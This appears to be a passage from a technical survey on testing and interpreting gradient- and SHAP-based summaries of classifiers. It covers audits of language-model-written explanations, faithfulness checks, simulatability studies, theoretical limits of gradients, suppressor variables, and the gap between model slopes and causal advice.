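The applicant in the audited case was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The classifier predicted default with a probability of 94%. The table lists the four factors in the language model's text and the most important factor missing from it.

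| Factor | Effect according to the scores | Effect according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raises risk | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Venture purpose | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Income | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Age | Lowers risk | Raises risk |

Three of the four directions are wrong. The loan amount had a score of 0.330, nearly three times the next largest, and is the obvious reason for high risk when someone asks to borrow a full year's income. The three reversed factors had much smaller scores, from −0.009 for age to −0.072 for the venture purpose. The language model added age, which was not among the four factors in the prompt.

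Pratama and Tseng propose three checks that a program can run on every text:

- **Membership:** every factor in the text must be among those supplied.
- **Direction:** the direction in the text must match the sign of the factor's score.
- **Coverage:** the text must mention the factor with the largest score.

This text fails all three checks. Pratama and Tseng recommend replacing any failing text with one from a fixed template. They say the checks need little extra computation because the scores are already in memory, but a program still has to extract the factors and directions from free-form prose, and it can also make mistakes.

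The scores were also uncertain. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently, and LIME's top feature came eleventh under SHAP. Averaging such different rankings produces a third ranking that matches neither. The prompt included only the four features with the largest scores, which on average accounted for 72% of an applicant's total SHAP score.

Pratama and Tseng also found that the SHAP value for income had its more common sign for only 53 of 100 applicants. They conclude that the direction of income's effect is close to a coin flip, and that this made a reversal more likely. But the sign of a SHAP value can vary between applicants even if the feature's effect never changes direction. This happens with debt in the credit model. If equal numbers of applicants had low and high debt, neither sign would apply to more than half of them. Pratama and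 Tseng did not calculate the sign share of the derivative, which would show whether the effect of income changes direction.

The audit covers one applicant, one prompt and a small language model from 2023, and its scores are not gradients. Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that it cannot show how often such texts fail. It does show that a reversal can occur even when the prompt states the directions in words.

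### Tests with more cases and newer models

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* covers more cases and more recent language models. The study used random forests and selected 400 people with unfavourable predictions, 100 each from data sets on German borrowers, Saudi employees, Portuguese pupils and American law students. Five language models each wrote an explanation for every person, using that person's details and three largest SHAP values. Some explanations contained plausible but false statements.

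A low error rate on such cases could be misleading. All 400 people had received an unfavourable prediction, so most of their strongest features probably counted against them, and a language model that called every feature unfavourable could score well. A test should include enough features that count in the person's favour, with a separate error rate for those features.

The false statements affected some social groups more than others, because the feature values that triggered them were more common in those groups. A more faithful language model removed this difference. A summary of gradients could also be accurate for most applicants and wrong for one region, so a single error rate for the whole text is not enough.

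Other systems measure how much of the evidence the text mentions. In *NEURON* (2026), narratives about clinical predictions mentioned features that made up 94% of the total SHAP score over 30 runs. This measure is stricter than the coverage check, which requires the text to mention only the largest factor. It still ignores direction, so a text that named every important feature but reversed the direction of each one's effect would have perfect coverage.

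The checker in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* tests direction, but it extracts only one sign for each feature. A gradient summary with conditions would therefore need a separate check for each region.

### Predicting the classifier from the text

In a more demanding test, a person or program sees only the text and must predict the classifier's output for new inputs. The share of correct answers depends on the numbers, the wording and the reader's ability to apply the text.

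In *MaNtLE*, Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) trained a language model to write descriptions that could pass such a test. They generated about 200,000 artificial data sets with five features each, whose labels followed a known rule, such as "If twqk equal to no, then it is seldom fem". The language model learned to write each data set's rule from about ten labelled rows. It can then describe a real classifier from only a few inputs and predictions, without gradients or any other access to the classifier. The most successful version, MaNtLE-PF, writes a candidate rule for each feature and keeps the one that best fits the rows it has seen.

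Menon and colleagues tested the system on data about income, travel insurance and reoffending, with four types of classifier for each. A program applied each explanation to the ten cases it was based on, then to new cases. The table gives the share of the program's predictions that matched the classifier's, averaged over the four types.

| Method | Income, same cases | Income, new cases | Insurance, same cases | Insurance, new cases | Reoffending, same cases | Reoffending, new cases |
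|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 53% | 50% | 53% | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| Anchors | 63% | 57% | 60% | 65% | 72% | 59% |
| MaNtLE-PF | 75% | 56% | 72% | 59% | 70% | 51% |

MaNtLE-PF fits the cases it has seen fairly well, but on new cases it does little better than chance and usually worse than Anchors. Using ten cases to choose the best of several rules favours rules that fit those cases by luck. A program that chooses regions and wording using its test cases would overestimate its accuracy in the same way. LIME's results are low partly because each method could query the classifier only 15 times, whereas LIME normally uses about 5,000 altered inputs.

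MaNtLE did better in a study with 23 crowd workers, who predicted the output of income classifiers before and after reading an explanation. This time, LIME and Anchors could make as many queries as they needed. Predictions improved in 46% of cases and got worse in 19% after workers read MaNtLE's rules. The figures were 15% and 38% with LIME, and 19% and 31% with Anchors. These percentages measure change rather than accuracy, so they don't show how well the workers ultimately understood the classifier. In a pilot study, workers had also struggled with words such as "seldom", so the researchers replaced those words with numerical confidence values. Gradient summaries that use "usually" or "nearly all" may need the same change.

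Readers can often guess a classifier's output without any explanation, so a test has to measure how much the explanation improves their predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured this for three language models that answered questions about a passage. GPT-5-mini, acting as the reader, saw a model's answer to one question and predicted the model's answer to another, then predicted again with an explanation of the first answer. The benefit of the explanation is the difference in accuracy between the two predictions.

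On 1,204 pairs of questions, a fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence in the passage raised accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. When another language model rewrote the same evidence more fluently, the gain was only about 2 points. Naming the most influential word had almost no effect. The template may have done better because it quoted the sentence in full, while the rewriter had to be concise. These results are for reading comprehension and attributions from altered inputs, so they may not carry over to gradients. They are still a reason to test a plain template before replacing it with smoother text.

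Hong and Roth also gave GPT-5-mini one model's step-by-step reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama-3-8B's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24 points when it predicted Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18 points when it predicted those of the other two models. Most of the benefit came from information about the passage, and the rest was specific to Llama. Similarly, the summary "Predicted risk rises with debt" could help a reader predict almost any credit model. A good test therefore needs a control group that reads a summary of a different classifier.

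An average gain can also hide explanations that do harm. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used five predictor models to test language models' explanations of their own behaviour, and counted an explanation as highly misleading if it caused all five to be wrong. About 7% of explanations from leading language models were highly misleading, as were about 15% of those from two small ones. To find which features are involved, the paper compares how often explanations mislead when a feature changes and when it doesn't. On data about breast cancer recurrence, explanations were most likely to mislead when radiation therapy changed. Changes in the most influential feature, the degree of malignancy, made no difference to how often explanations misled. The same comparison could identify which feature a gradient summary describes worst.

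### Redrawing the boundary from a stated rule

If a text describes a classifier's decisions, a program can turn it into a rule, apply the rule to a grid of inputs and compare the results with the classifier's labels. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) redrew boundaries this way in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. They used 20 artificial data sets with two features and classes arranged in patterns such as spirals, stripes and checkerboards. Claude Opus 4.6 received 160 labelled points from each data set and, in a single reply, had to label 40 new points, explain its rule in words and write it as a formula. The researchers then used the formula to draw the boundary.

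In 6 of the 20 tasks, both the model's predictions and the stated rule matched the true pattern. In 4 tasks, the predictions largely matched it but the rule did not, and in the other 10, neither did. Where both were wrong, the rule might still have described the predictions correctly. The clearest mismatches between rule and predictions are therefore the 4 tasks where only the rule was wrong, out of the 10 tasks with good predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki judged the matches by eye from one reply per data set.

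Claude was also describing its own predictions without any measurements of them, which is harder than wording a table of gradient statistics. The error rate is therefore weak evidence about such summaries, but the method is useful for them. For example, the sentence "The lender refuses applicants with above-average debt" can be treated as a rule that refuses whenever u is above 0. This rule matches the credit model's decision everywhere on the scale when the threshold is 0.5, but for only 64% of the area when the threshold is 0.2, because the lender then also refuses many applicants with below-average debt. The sentence "Predicted risk rises with debt" cannot be tested this way because it does not specify where the decision changes.

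In other experiments by Garnelo and Czarnecki, Claude became worse at learning from labelled examples as the number of columns grew, while all eight conventional methods stayed level or improved. But Claude could almost always find and copy a particular column among as many as 60 others. A language model used as the reader in a test of a summary should therefore receive the summary and the case in question, without a table of examples. Otherwise, its difficulty with wide tables could be mistaken for a fault in the summary.

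### Stated directions and measured directions

A language model could write "Risk rises with debt" without any measurements, because that is usually true. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) examined how well such general statements match a model's behaviour. They used three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to estimate the probability that borrowers would repay LendingClub loans. They then prompted each model to label each feature's effect as positive, negative or neutral, and compared the labels with SHAP values for 250 loans.

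According to all three models' answers, a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. The SHAP values matched this for two of the models, but showed that high ratios raised Gemma-2-9B's predicted probability of repayment. For the lender's credit grade, the stated and measured directions matched in all three models. AlMarri and colleagues examined only these two features in detail and calculated the SHAP values from only four random orderings of the features, so the comparison is only suggestive.

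*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) reports a similar comparison on financial data. Gemma-2-9B's stated directions agreed with its SHAP values 50.0% of the time on average, and 57.2% when it also had to give reasons. The paper suggests that the models infer directions from feature names.

AlMarri and colleagues also trained LightGBM, a tree ensemble, on the same loans. It associated higher interest rates with a higher probability of repayment, while all three language models associated them with a lower one. A language model that relied on the name "interest rate" would probably have given the wrong direction for LightGBM, which would be a serious error in a summary. Surprising directions like this one make the best test cases because a summary will be right only if it is based on the measurements.

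### What readers gain

Forrest and colleagues compared a text explanation with a table of the same LIME scores. Both explained why a neural network had refused an applicant credit, and 39 people recruited through social media each saw one of the two. The text came from a template and mentioned all nine features.

| Measure | Table (16 people) | Text (23 people) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
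| Own rating of understanding, out of 5 | 3.63 | 4.35 | Yes |
| Correct on the most influential feature | 81% | 91% | No |
| Correct on features in favour of credit | 90% | 64% | Yes |
| Correct on features against credit | 93% | 83% | No |
| Agreement that the decision was close, out of 5 (1 is correct) | 2.00 | 1.30 | Yes |

People who read the text felt they understood the decision better than those who read the table. They also gave better answers about whether the decision was close, but were much worse at identifying the features in the applicant's favour. The layout may explain both differences in their answers, because the text stated that 81% of the total influence was towards refusal, which nearly answers whether the decision was close, but left the favourable features until the last sentence. The study used one decision and 39 mostly male and highly educated participants, so it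 cannot establish whether text is generally better than a table.

Forrest and colleagues deliberately chose an applicant whom the network refused even though the data set recorded a good outcome. Both groups still said that an explanation like the one they saw would increase their trust in a decision, with average ratings of 4.06 for the table and 4.35 for the text. Ratings of trust therefore don't show whether readers can recognise a bad decision.

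More recent research suggests that explanations can make this harder. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) reviews several user studies of feature importance scores. In one, people who saw clear scores were worse at detecting a faulty model than people who saw no explanation. In another, the scores did not improve joint decisions by people and AI, and led people to accept wrong predictions. In a third, they increased confidence but not understanding. Karolczak and Stefanowski argue for explanations based on typical examples, so they have a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of scores. The studies did not test sentences, but sentences may well have similar effects, since Feldhus and colleagues' participants preferred explanations that did not help them predict what the classifier would do.

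A user study should measure what readers can do with a summary, and include some cases where the classifier is wrong. If people who read the summary accept more of these wrong predictions than people who don't, the summary does harm even if every sentence is true.

### A test protocol for a gradient summary

The following protocol combines these methods. Before generating a summary, the analyst sets aside some cases and chooses the step size for each feature, the smallest change that counts as a rise or fall, and the required scores. Each test uses only the cases set aside.

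The program first checks every statement against its record, as described in the previous section. This tests only the wording, so a text that fails can be corrected before anyone tests it against the classifier.

Next comes sign agreement. For each statement, the program takes the cases that meet its condition, increases the feature by one step and runs the classifier again. The agreement for region r is

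Aᵣ = (cases in r whose prediction moves as stated) / (all cases in r).

Running the classifier is a better test of the sentences than recalculating the gradients. If the gradients came from a model that imitates the classifier poorly, recalculating them would repeat the error. If the sentences match the records they were written from but agree poorly with the classifier's outputs, the fault lies in the gradients or the regions.

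Suppose a program has placed the cutoff for credit lines at u = 0.2 instead of 0, and the test applicants are spread evenly over the debt scale. The statement for applicants above the cutoff is always correct. The statement for those below it is wrong for everyone between 0 and 0.2, so agreement there is 83%. Agreement over all applicants is 90%, so a test that required only 90% overall would not detect the misplaced cutoff.

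Agreement rates for small regions also need a margin of error. If 45 of 50 cases agree, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, compared with about 87% to 92% if 450 of 500 agree.

The third test is coverage, which detects omissions. Feldhus and colleagues' measure for words can be adapted to regions:

coverage = Σ |∂p/∂xⱼ| over the case–feature pairs that a statement describes, divided by Σ |∂p/∂xⱼ| over all pairs.

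For the four applicants in the credit model, a summary that mentions only debt has 58% coverage. Adding the effect of credit lines for applicants with high debt raises this to 79%, and adding the effect for those with low debt raises it to 100%. The features need comparable scales, and for a tree ensemble the program should use changes over a fixed step instead of derivatives.

The last test measures whether readers can use the summary to predict how the classifier's output changes. Readers see a real case and a version with one feature changed, then say whether the predicted risk rises, falls or hardly changes. One group gets no summary, another gets the real one, and a third gets a summary of a different classifier. Half of the questions about credit lines should concern applicants with high debt and half applicants with low debt. Someone who assumes that more credit lines always mean more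 risk will then get 50% of these questions right without a summary, while the correct summary gives readers enough information to answer them all. The analyst should also count answers that the summary changes from right to wrong. A language model can serve as the reader in early trials, but it may correctly apply a complicated condition that people would misread, so the final test needs people from the intended audience.

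If the summary describes decisions, readers should also predict the label at the stated threshold, mostly for cases near the boundary. If it describes only directions, the test should include some questions readers can't answer from the summary, such as "Would another credit line change the lender's decision?" The share of readers who correctly choose "Cannot tell from the summary" shows how many recognise its limits.

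## What gradient summaries leave out or get wrong

A gradient summary can mislead even if its wording passes every check. Gradients describe how a model's output responds to tiny changes around particular inputs, and the model's predictions may be wrong. Readers usually want to know about larger changes, other cases and real outcomes. Most of the resulting errors have at least a partial remedy.

### Long steps

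For the applicant at (−1, −1) in the credit model, the predicted risk is 0.269 and the v entry of the gradient is −0.197. To estimate the risk with many credit lines instead of few, someone might multiply that slope by the step of 2. This gives a fall of 0.393 and a risk of −0.124, which is impossible for a probability. The model actually predicts a risk of 0.047.

The extrapolation fails because the curve flattens as the risk approaches zero. If the second derivative along a step of length h never exceeds L in absolute value, the error is at most Lh²/2. Here L is 0.096, so the error for a step of 2 is at most 0.192, and the actual error is 0.172. For a step of 0.2 the limit is only 0.002, because the limit is proportional to the square of the step length.

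Extrapolating the log-odds instead gives exactly 0.047, because they are linear in v when only v changes. This method no longer works when both features change. Suppose the same applicant moves to (0.5, 1), with somewhat more debt than average and many credit lines. Extrapolating the probability predicts a fall of 0.098, and extrapolating the log-odds predicts a fall to 0.182, but the risk rises to 0.818. The applicant has crossed into the region where extra credit lines raise the risk, and the gradient at the starting point does not show this reversal.

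Anyone who can run the classifier can easily fix this by having the program report a forward marginal effect for the full step instead of a slope. If the program does report a slope, the sentence should include a step size for which the slope is accurate.

### Peaks and flat areas

A derivative of zero may mean that a feature has no effect nearby or that the probability has reached its highest or lowest point. The second case occurs in the earlier example from Baehrens and colleagues, where one class has clusters of another to its left and right.

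Their suggestion of using second derivatives works as follows. If q is the probability that a case belongs to any class other than the one it received, then for a small step ε

q(x + ε) − q(x) ≈ ∇q · ε + ½ εᵀHε,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. At the peak the gradient term vanishes and only the second term remains. Among all steps of the same length, that term is largest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, which in this example is the horizontal axis. Replacing ε with −ε leaves the term unchanged, which is why the result is an axis without a direction.

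A summary sentence needs a different form when the first derivative for a feature is zero but the second is not. In an invented hospital model, predicted risk is 1 − 0.9e^(−t²), where t measures how far a patient's temperature is from normal. At t = 0, the risk is 0.1, the first derivative is zero and the second derivative is 1.8. Moving half a unit in either direction raises the risk to 0.30. A program that checks only first derivatives would report that temperature hardly affects this patient's risk. A program that also checks the second derivative can write "Predicted risk is lowest at a normal temperature and rises if the temperature moves in either direction."

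In a completely flat area the Hessian is also zero, and Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy then gives no meaningful explanation. Besides the wider Parzen windows described earlier, they suggest explanations based on the distance to the decision boundary, but expect these to take a lot of computation. Careful wording is a simpler precaution. When saturation or a flat area makes a derivative vanish, the program can write "Small changes in income hardly affect this prediction", but it must test larger changes before it can write "Income does not matter."

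### What one gradient tells a reader

Suppose a lender tells an applicant only two things about its model: the predicted risk is 0.731 and the gradient is (0.197, 0.197). *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to work out what the applicant has learned.

They start with the set F of all functions that the model could be, given what the applicant already knows. Learning the prediction f(x₀) narrows this set to

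F_predict = {g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)}.

Learning the explanation E(f, x₀) as well narrows it further to

F_explain = {g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}.

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function. It is informative if it also makes the remaining set less complex:

Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict).

Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. One draws n inputs x₁, …, xₙ at random, gives each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and looks for the function in the set that matches the labels best. The complexity is the average of the best score over many such draws:

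Rₙ(F) = E[sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ)], with the supremum (the highest attainable value) taken over all g in F.

A set with one function has zero complexity, because a fixed function matches coin tosses no better than chance, while a set that can reproduce any pattern of labels has high complexity.

This definition excludes some empty explanations, such as repeating the prediction as its own explanation. That is perfectly faithful to the model, but it doesn't narrow down which function the model computes. Neither does a plausible story that a developer invents without looking at the model.

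How informative a gradient is depends on what the reader already knows about the model. A reader who knows that the model is linear can determine it completely from the prediction and the gradient. But the gradient is uninformative to someone who knows only that the model is differentiable and that its outputs stay within fixed limits.

The proof starts with a function in F_predict that fits the random labels as well as possible. The n random inputs almost certainly do not include x₀, so some small region around x₀ contains none of them. Inside that region, one can change the function so that its gradient at x₀ equals the gradient in the explanation. The altered function remains differentiable and fits the labels equally well, but it now belongs to F_explain. Both sets therefore have the same complexity. In the applicant's case, some differentiable function has exactly the stated risk and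 gradient at (1, −1) and gives a risk of 0.1 to someone with slightly more credit lines.

The same argument covers polynomials of unlimited degree and functions that follow a straight line closely but have tiny, steep wiggles. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000v) to the credit model's output changes no prediction by more than 0.1 percentage points, but it adds between −1 and 1 to the v entry of the gradient. Near (1, −1), where the original entry is 0.197, the new one would be negative at about 44% of positions. The gradient would mostly reflect the wiggle. Increasing v by 0.1 and running the model again avoids the problem, because the risk rises by 0.019 and the wiggle can change that increase by at most 0.002.

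### Conditions that make a gradient informative

Günther and colleagues first tried to restore information by limiting how steep the function can be. This is not enough, because a function with limited slope can follow the stated gradient for a millionth of a unit and then turn around. A limit on how fast the gradient changes is needed as well. They prove that gradients are informative for all functions that satisfy

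‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ α and ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y. The first condition limits the slope and the second limits the curvature. A function that satisfies both needs some distance to turn, so its gradient at x₀ restricts its values nearby. Polynomials with a limited degree and limited coefficients satisfy both conditions.

Alternatively, a locally stable explanation gives the gradient at x₀, a radius r and a number δ, and guarantees that the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance within distance r of x₀. It is informative for every differentiable function with a limited slope, even one that curves sharply elsewhere. A lender could provide this explanation without revealing the rest of its model.

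How much this matters in practice depends partly on the reader. The negative result applies to an applicant who knows almost nothing about the model and cannot query it. An analyst with access to the classifier can estimate its curvature, test nearby cases, or use known properties of the model, such as its being a small network with smooth activations. Günther and colleagues point out that accurate image classifiers with low curvature exist, so the curvature condition is also less restrictive than it may sound.

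Gradients count as "informative" if they reduce complexity by any amount, so the positive result is weaker than it sounds. When β = 0, the function is linear and one gradient gives its slope everywhere. As β grows, the gradient restricts the function less, and Günther and colleagues leave open how large β can be before gradients stop being useful. They describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient, because a reader may be unable to use the information an explanation contains.

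### Between the sampled cases

These proofs concern one explanation at one input, while a summary may combine thousands of gradients. Günther and colleagues note that the negative result extends to any number of explanations that are individually uninformative. A finite sample of gradients also doesn't determine how a smooth function behaves between samples, because the function can change direction there.

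Suppose a model with a single feature computes the probability 0.5 + 0.05v + 0.05 × sin(2πv) for v between −1 and 1, and the program calculates the derivative at v = −1, 0 and 1. It gets 0.364 each time and writes "The probability rises steadily with v." But the probability falls over about 45% of that range, and its average slope across the range is only 0.05. More samples would reveal this particular pattern, but for any finite set of samples, some faster wave would go undetected.

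A limit on curvature rules out waves that are too fast. Suppose a partial derivative equals g at some input and changes by at most L per unit of distance. At distance d it then differs from g by at most Ld, so it keeps its sign as long as

d < |g| / L.

If the derivative is 0.12 and its Lipschitz constant L is 0.3, its sign stays the same within a distance of 0.4, so one gradient supports a statement about direction throughout that neighbourhood.

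In the credit model, the v entry changes by at most 0.25 per unit of distance anywhere on the scale. For the applicant at (1, −1), the entry is 0.197, so its sign must stay positive within a distance of 0.79. This is quite close to the actual distance of 1, at which the sign changes at u = 0. For the applicant at (1, 1), the entry is only 0.045, so the guaranteed distance drops to 0.18, although the sign again changes only at a distance of 1. The guaranteed distance never exceeds the actual distance to a sign change, but it can be far shorter where the probability is nearly flat.

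A direction is guaranteed for a whole region only if the neighbourhoods cover that region. With a radius of 0.4 and features running from −1 to 1, a regular grid needs 16 points for two features and about a billion for ten. A program can rarely check enough points for a realistic classifier, and it would also have to establish L, which is difficult for a large network.

Testing a statement on held-out cases only estimates the share of cases for which it holds, with a margin of error that depends on the number of cases rather than the number of features. The estimate applies to the population the cases came from and the step size used in the test. The direction could still be reversed for a small group that the sample misses, so the evidence can support "for 93% of the applicants tested" but not "for every applicant."

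### Attributions that use more of the model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that methods that examine more of the model than the small neighbourhood gradients depend on can be worse than gradients for questions about local behaviour. Its main result covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is the summing property described earlier for integrated gradients. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

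For moderately rich sets of models, which include neural networks, such attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. For example, suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0.2 when the feature is 0 (the baseline) and 0.6 when the feature is 1 (the case being explained). Completeness requires the attribution to equal the change in output, 0.4. In one such model, the output might keep rising as the feature increases from 0 to 1 and beyond. In another, it might rise to 0.8 and already be falling when the feature reaches 1. The attribution is 0.4 for both, so it cannot show whether increasing the feature further would raise or lower the output.

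The plain gradient does not satisfy completeness, and it distinguishes these two models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly describes local behaviour for small enough steps. This is compatible with Günther and colleagues' negative result. If a model is differentiable and the derivative is not zero, the sign is always correct for some short enough step, but a reader who knows nothing about the curvature cannot tell how short that step must be.

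Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly, then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. This can take many evaluations when there are many features and possible changes, and gradients can help researchers decide which to run first.

Günther and colleagues likewise find that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth. Even for additive models, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution, it is uninformative if the curve for each feature can be arbitrarily complicated.

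### Features that move together

A partial derivative holds the other features fixed, so when features are correlated, it can differ greatly from what a reader sees by comparing real people.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) discusses a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model compares each reading with the normal value for the patient's age. Suppose normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the model computes risk as sigmoid(0.1e − 2), where e is the excess over normal. A reading of 140 is 20 above normal at age 40 but only 5 above normal at age 70, so the predicted risk is 0.50 for the younger patient and 0.18 for the older one. The derivative of predicted risk with respect to age is negative for every patient.

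Suppose a model predicts risk from how far a patient's blood pressure exceeds the norm for their age. A program would write "Predicted risk falls with age." But if the excess is equally common at all ages, older and younger patients have the same predicted risk on average. Adding "at the same blood pressure" would make the sentence correct. Age is a suppressor variable here, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but helps the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that give such features non-zero scores.

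The tests described earlier would not catch this misunderstanding. The sign agreement test changes a patient's age while keeping blood pressure fixed, so the sentence passes. Removing age from the model makes its predictions worse, so age looks relevant on that test too. Both results are correct, but neither shows that age is associated with the disease.

Suppressors are a particular problem in audits for discrimination. A hiring model may have a non-zero slope for sex because it exploits a link between sex and the outcome, or because it removes an irrelevant difference between men and women from a test score. The gradient looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an auditor has to know how the features and the outcome are related in the data.

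Haufe and colleagues recommend Pattern methods, which relate a linear model's output to each feature separately instead of using the model's weights. In their two test problems, this correctly gives suppressors a score of zero, and later versions extend the idea to non-linear models. Pattern scores and gradients measure different things, so a summary could include both: "On average, the model predicts the same risk for older and younger patients, but among patients with the same blood pressure, it predicts a lower risk for older ones."

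Near-duplicate features cause a different problem, because models that make nearly the same predictions can have different gradients. Suppose a lender records each applicant's debt from two sources, as d₁ and d₂, and the figures are almost always equal. Models with logits 0.6d₁ + 0.4d₂, 0.4d₁ + 0.6d₂ and 3d₁ − 2d₂ then make nearly the same predictions. But the first gives more weight to d₁, the second gives more weight to d₂, and the third has a negative slope for d₂. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and that the order of a collinear pair is effectively a coin flip. They propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models.

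Their theorem concerns rankings, but the third model shows that signs can be unstable too. When both figures rise together, the logit rises at a rate of 1 in all three models. A program can therefore combine the two features and write "Predicted risk rises when recorded debt rises in both sources", which is true whichever of the three models training produces.

### Directions that the data never take

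The two debt figures rarely move in opposite directions, so the training data contain almost no evidence about how the model should classify such cases. The same lack of evidence applies to most directions in image and text inputs.

Melamed and Caruana (2023), in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers*, represented each film review as 32,000 numbers, 64 for each of 500 words. About 6,000 directions contained practically all the variation between reviews. A gradient can also point in the other 26,000 or so directions, in which real reviews barely differ.

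Gradients are provably unreliable in directions outside the data in a simplified case, where the networks have two layers and the data lie in a flat subspace with ℓ directions outside it. Training hardly changes the part of the gradient outside the subspace, which depends mainly on the network's random starting weights. If ℓ is a fixed share of all directions, the off-data gradients of two networks trained on the same data have a cosine similarity of at most about 1/√ℓ, with high probability. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. For 26,000 directions, the bound would be on the order of 0.01. The two networks could therefore classify every real review identically and still have almost unrelated gradients outside the data.

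Earlier work showed that the parts of a gradient that point away from the data can be large, so they may dominate the gradient. Ranking words by the size of their gradients can then produce a list that mostly reflects the classifier's weights before training.

Melamed and Caruana address this by training several more networks on the same data with different starting weights. For each word in a review, they calculate the average absolute cosine similarity between the original network's gradient and those of the others. They discard words with unusually large gradients and keep those for which the similarity is highest. For a negative review of an action film, the largest gradients belonged to neutral words, while the new method selected phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". A reader will find these more convincing, but that alone does not prove that the classifier relied on them.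 The method also discards signs, so it does not show the direction of each word's influence.

Similar instability appears in medicine. In *Signal or noise?*, the attribution maps of electrocardiogram classifiers had an average correlation of only 0.52 between networks trained with different random seeds, although all the networks performed well. The study used several attribution methods, not only plain gradients.

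Retrained networks can have different gradients that are all correct, since each gradient describes its own network. Someone who wants to learn about film reviews should drop the off-data part, because another training run would replace it, but a security audit of one particular network should include it, because a tiny, unnatural change to the input in one of those directions may change that network's decision. A summary that keeps only what several networks agree on should be labeled as describing what such networks tend to learn from the data.

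### Slopes, causes and advice

"Predicted risk falls when debt falls" is a statement about the model. A reader may take it to mean that paying off debt will lower the predicted risk, or even make default less likely. Both claims need evidence that the gradient does not contain.

Changing one thing in real life usually changes others. For the applicant at (−1, −1), an extra credit line lowers the predicted risk if debt stays the same, but people tend to open credit lines in order to borrow. If each additional unit of v brings 1.5 units of debt with it, the total rate of change is

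−0.197 + 1.5 × 0.197 = 0.098,

so the predicted risk rises. In the blood pressure example, a patient who grows ten years older and whose pressure rises by the normal 5 points keeps exactly the same predicted risk, although the derivative with respect to age is negative.

An action that changes the prediction may not change the outcome. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. Treating the behaviour could lower the predicted probability of the condition but would not cure the condition. They consider advice based on such changes relevant only to someone who wants to alter the model's output, and they call it irresponsible to apply that advice to the outcome.

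Algorithmic recourse methods look for actions a person could take to get a better decision. Some use a causal model, which specifies how changing one feature affects the others, to find the smallest set of actions that changes the prediction. According to Haufe and colleagues, this in general requires perfect knowledge of the causal model, which is rarely available and cannot be obtained from observational data alone. Some versions work with partial knowledge. These methods still aim to change the prediction, so evidence about actual defaults or recoveries has to come from elsewhere, such as an experiment.

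A summary can at least be worded to avoid suggesting causation. Instead of "More debt increases risk", which sounds like an effect, it can say "The model gives a higher risk to applicants with more debt whose other details are the same", which describes a comparison between applicants.

### When the predicted risk is inaccurate

A summary can describe a model correctly even where the model is wrong, as with the pneumonia patients. Baehrens and colleagues fitted a linear model to their triangle data, which no linear model can separate properly, and the gradients correctly described the unsuitable model. Similarly, if a model trained on one population scores another, a summary can describe the model correctly even where its predictions are wrong for the new population.

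Miscalibration affects the effect sizes in a summary more than their directions. Suppose the credit model is overconfident and an applicant's true log-odds of default are half the predicted ones. The true probability of default is then 0.62 at (1, −1), where the model predicts 0.73, and 0.82 at (1, 1), where it predicts 0.95. The table compares the effect of credit lines on the two probabilities.

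| Applicant | Slope of predicted risk | Slope of actual default probability |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), few credit lines | 0.197 | 0.118 |
| (1, 1), many credit lines | 0.045 | 0.075 |

The model overstates the slope for the first applicant by about two thirds and understates it for the second by about 40%. A program would report that credit lines matter over four times as much for the first applicant as for the second, when they actually matter less than twice as much. The signs are all correct because the actual probability rises whenever the predicted one does.

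An analyst can often correct miscalibrated probabilities by fitting an increasing curve c that converts predicted probabilities into observed frequencies, using cases not used in training. The gradient of the corrected probability is c′(p)∇p, so the correction changes the gradient's length but not its direction. A single curve may still be wrong for a particular group. For example, if a model is accurate overall but overstates the risk of self-employed applicants in proportion to their debt, the slope with respect to debt also needs to be checked separately for that group. Without such checks, the summary should call the number "the model's predicted risk" rather than the chance that an applicant will default.

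### Legal duties to explain

Some laws give people a right to an explanation when an automated system affects them. Günther and colleagues cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as an example, and note that its interpretation is still debated. Haufe and colleagues cite a requirement in the 2021 proposal for the Act that organisations using a high-risk system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

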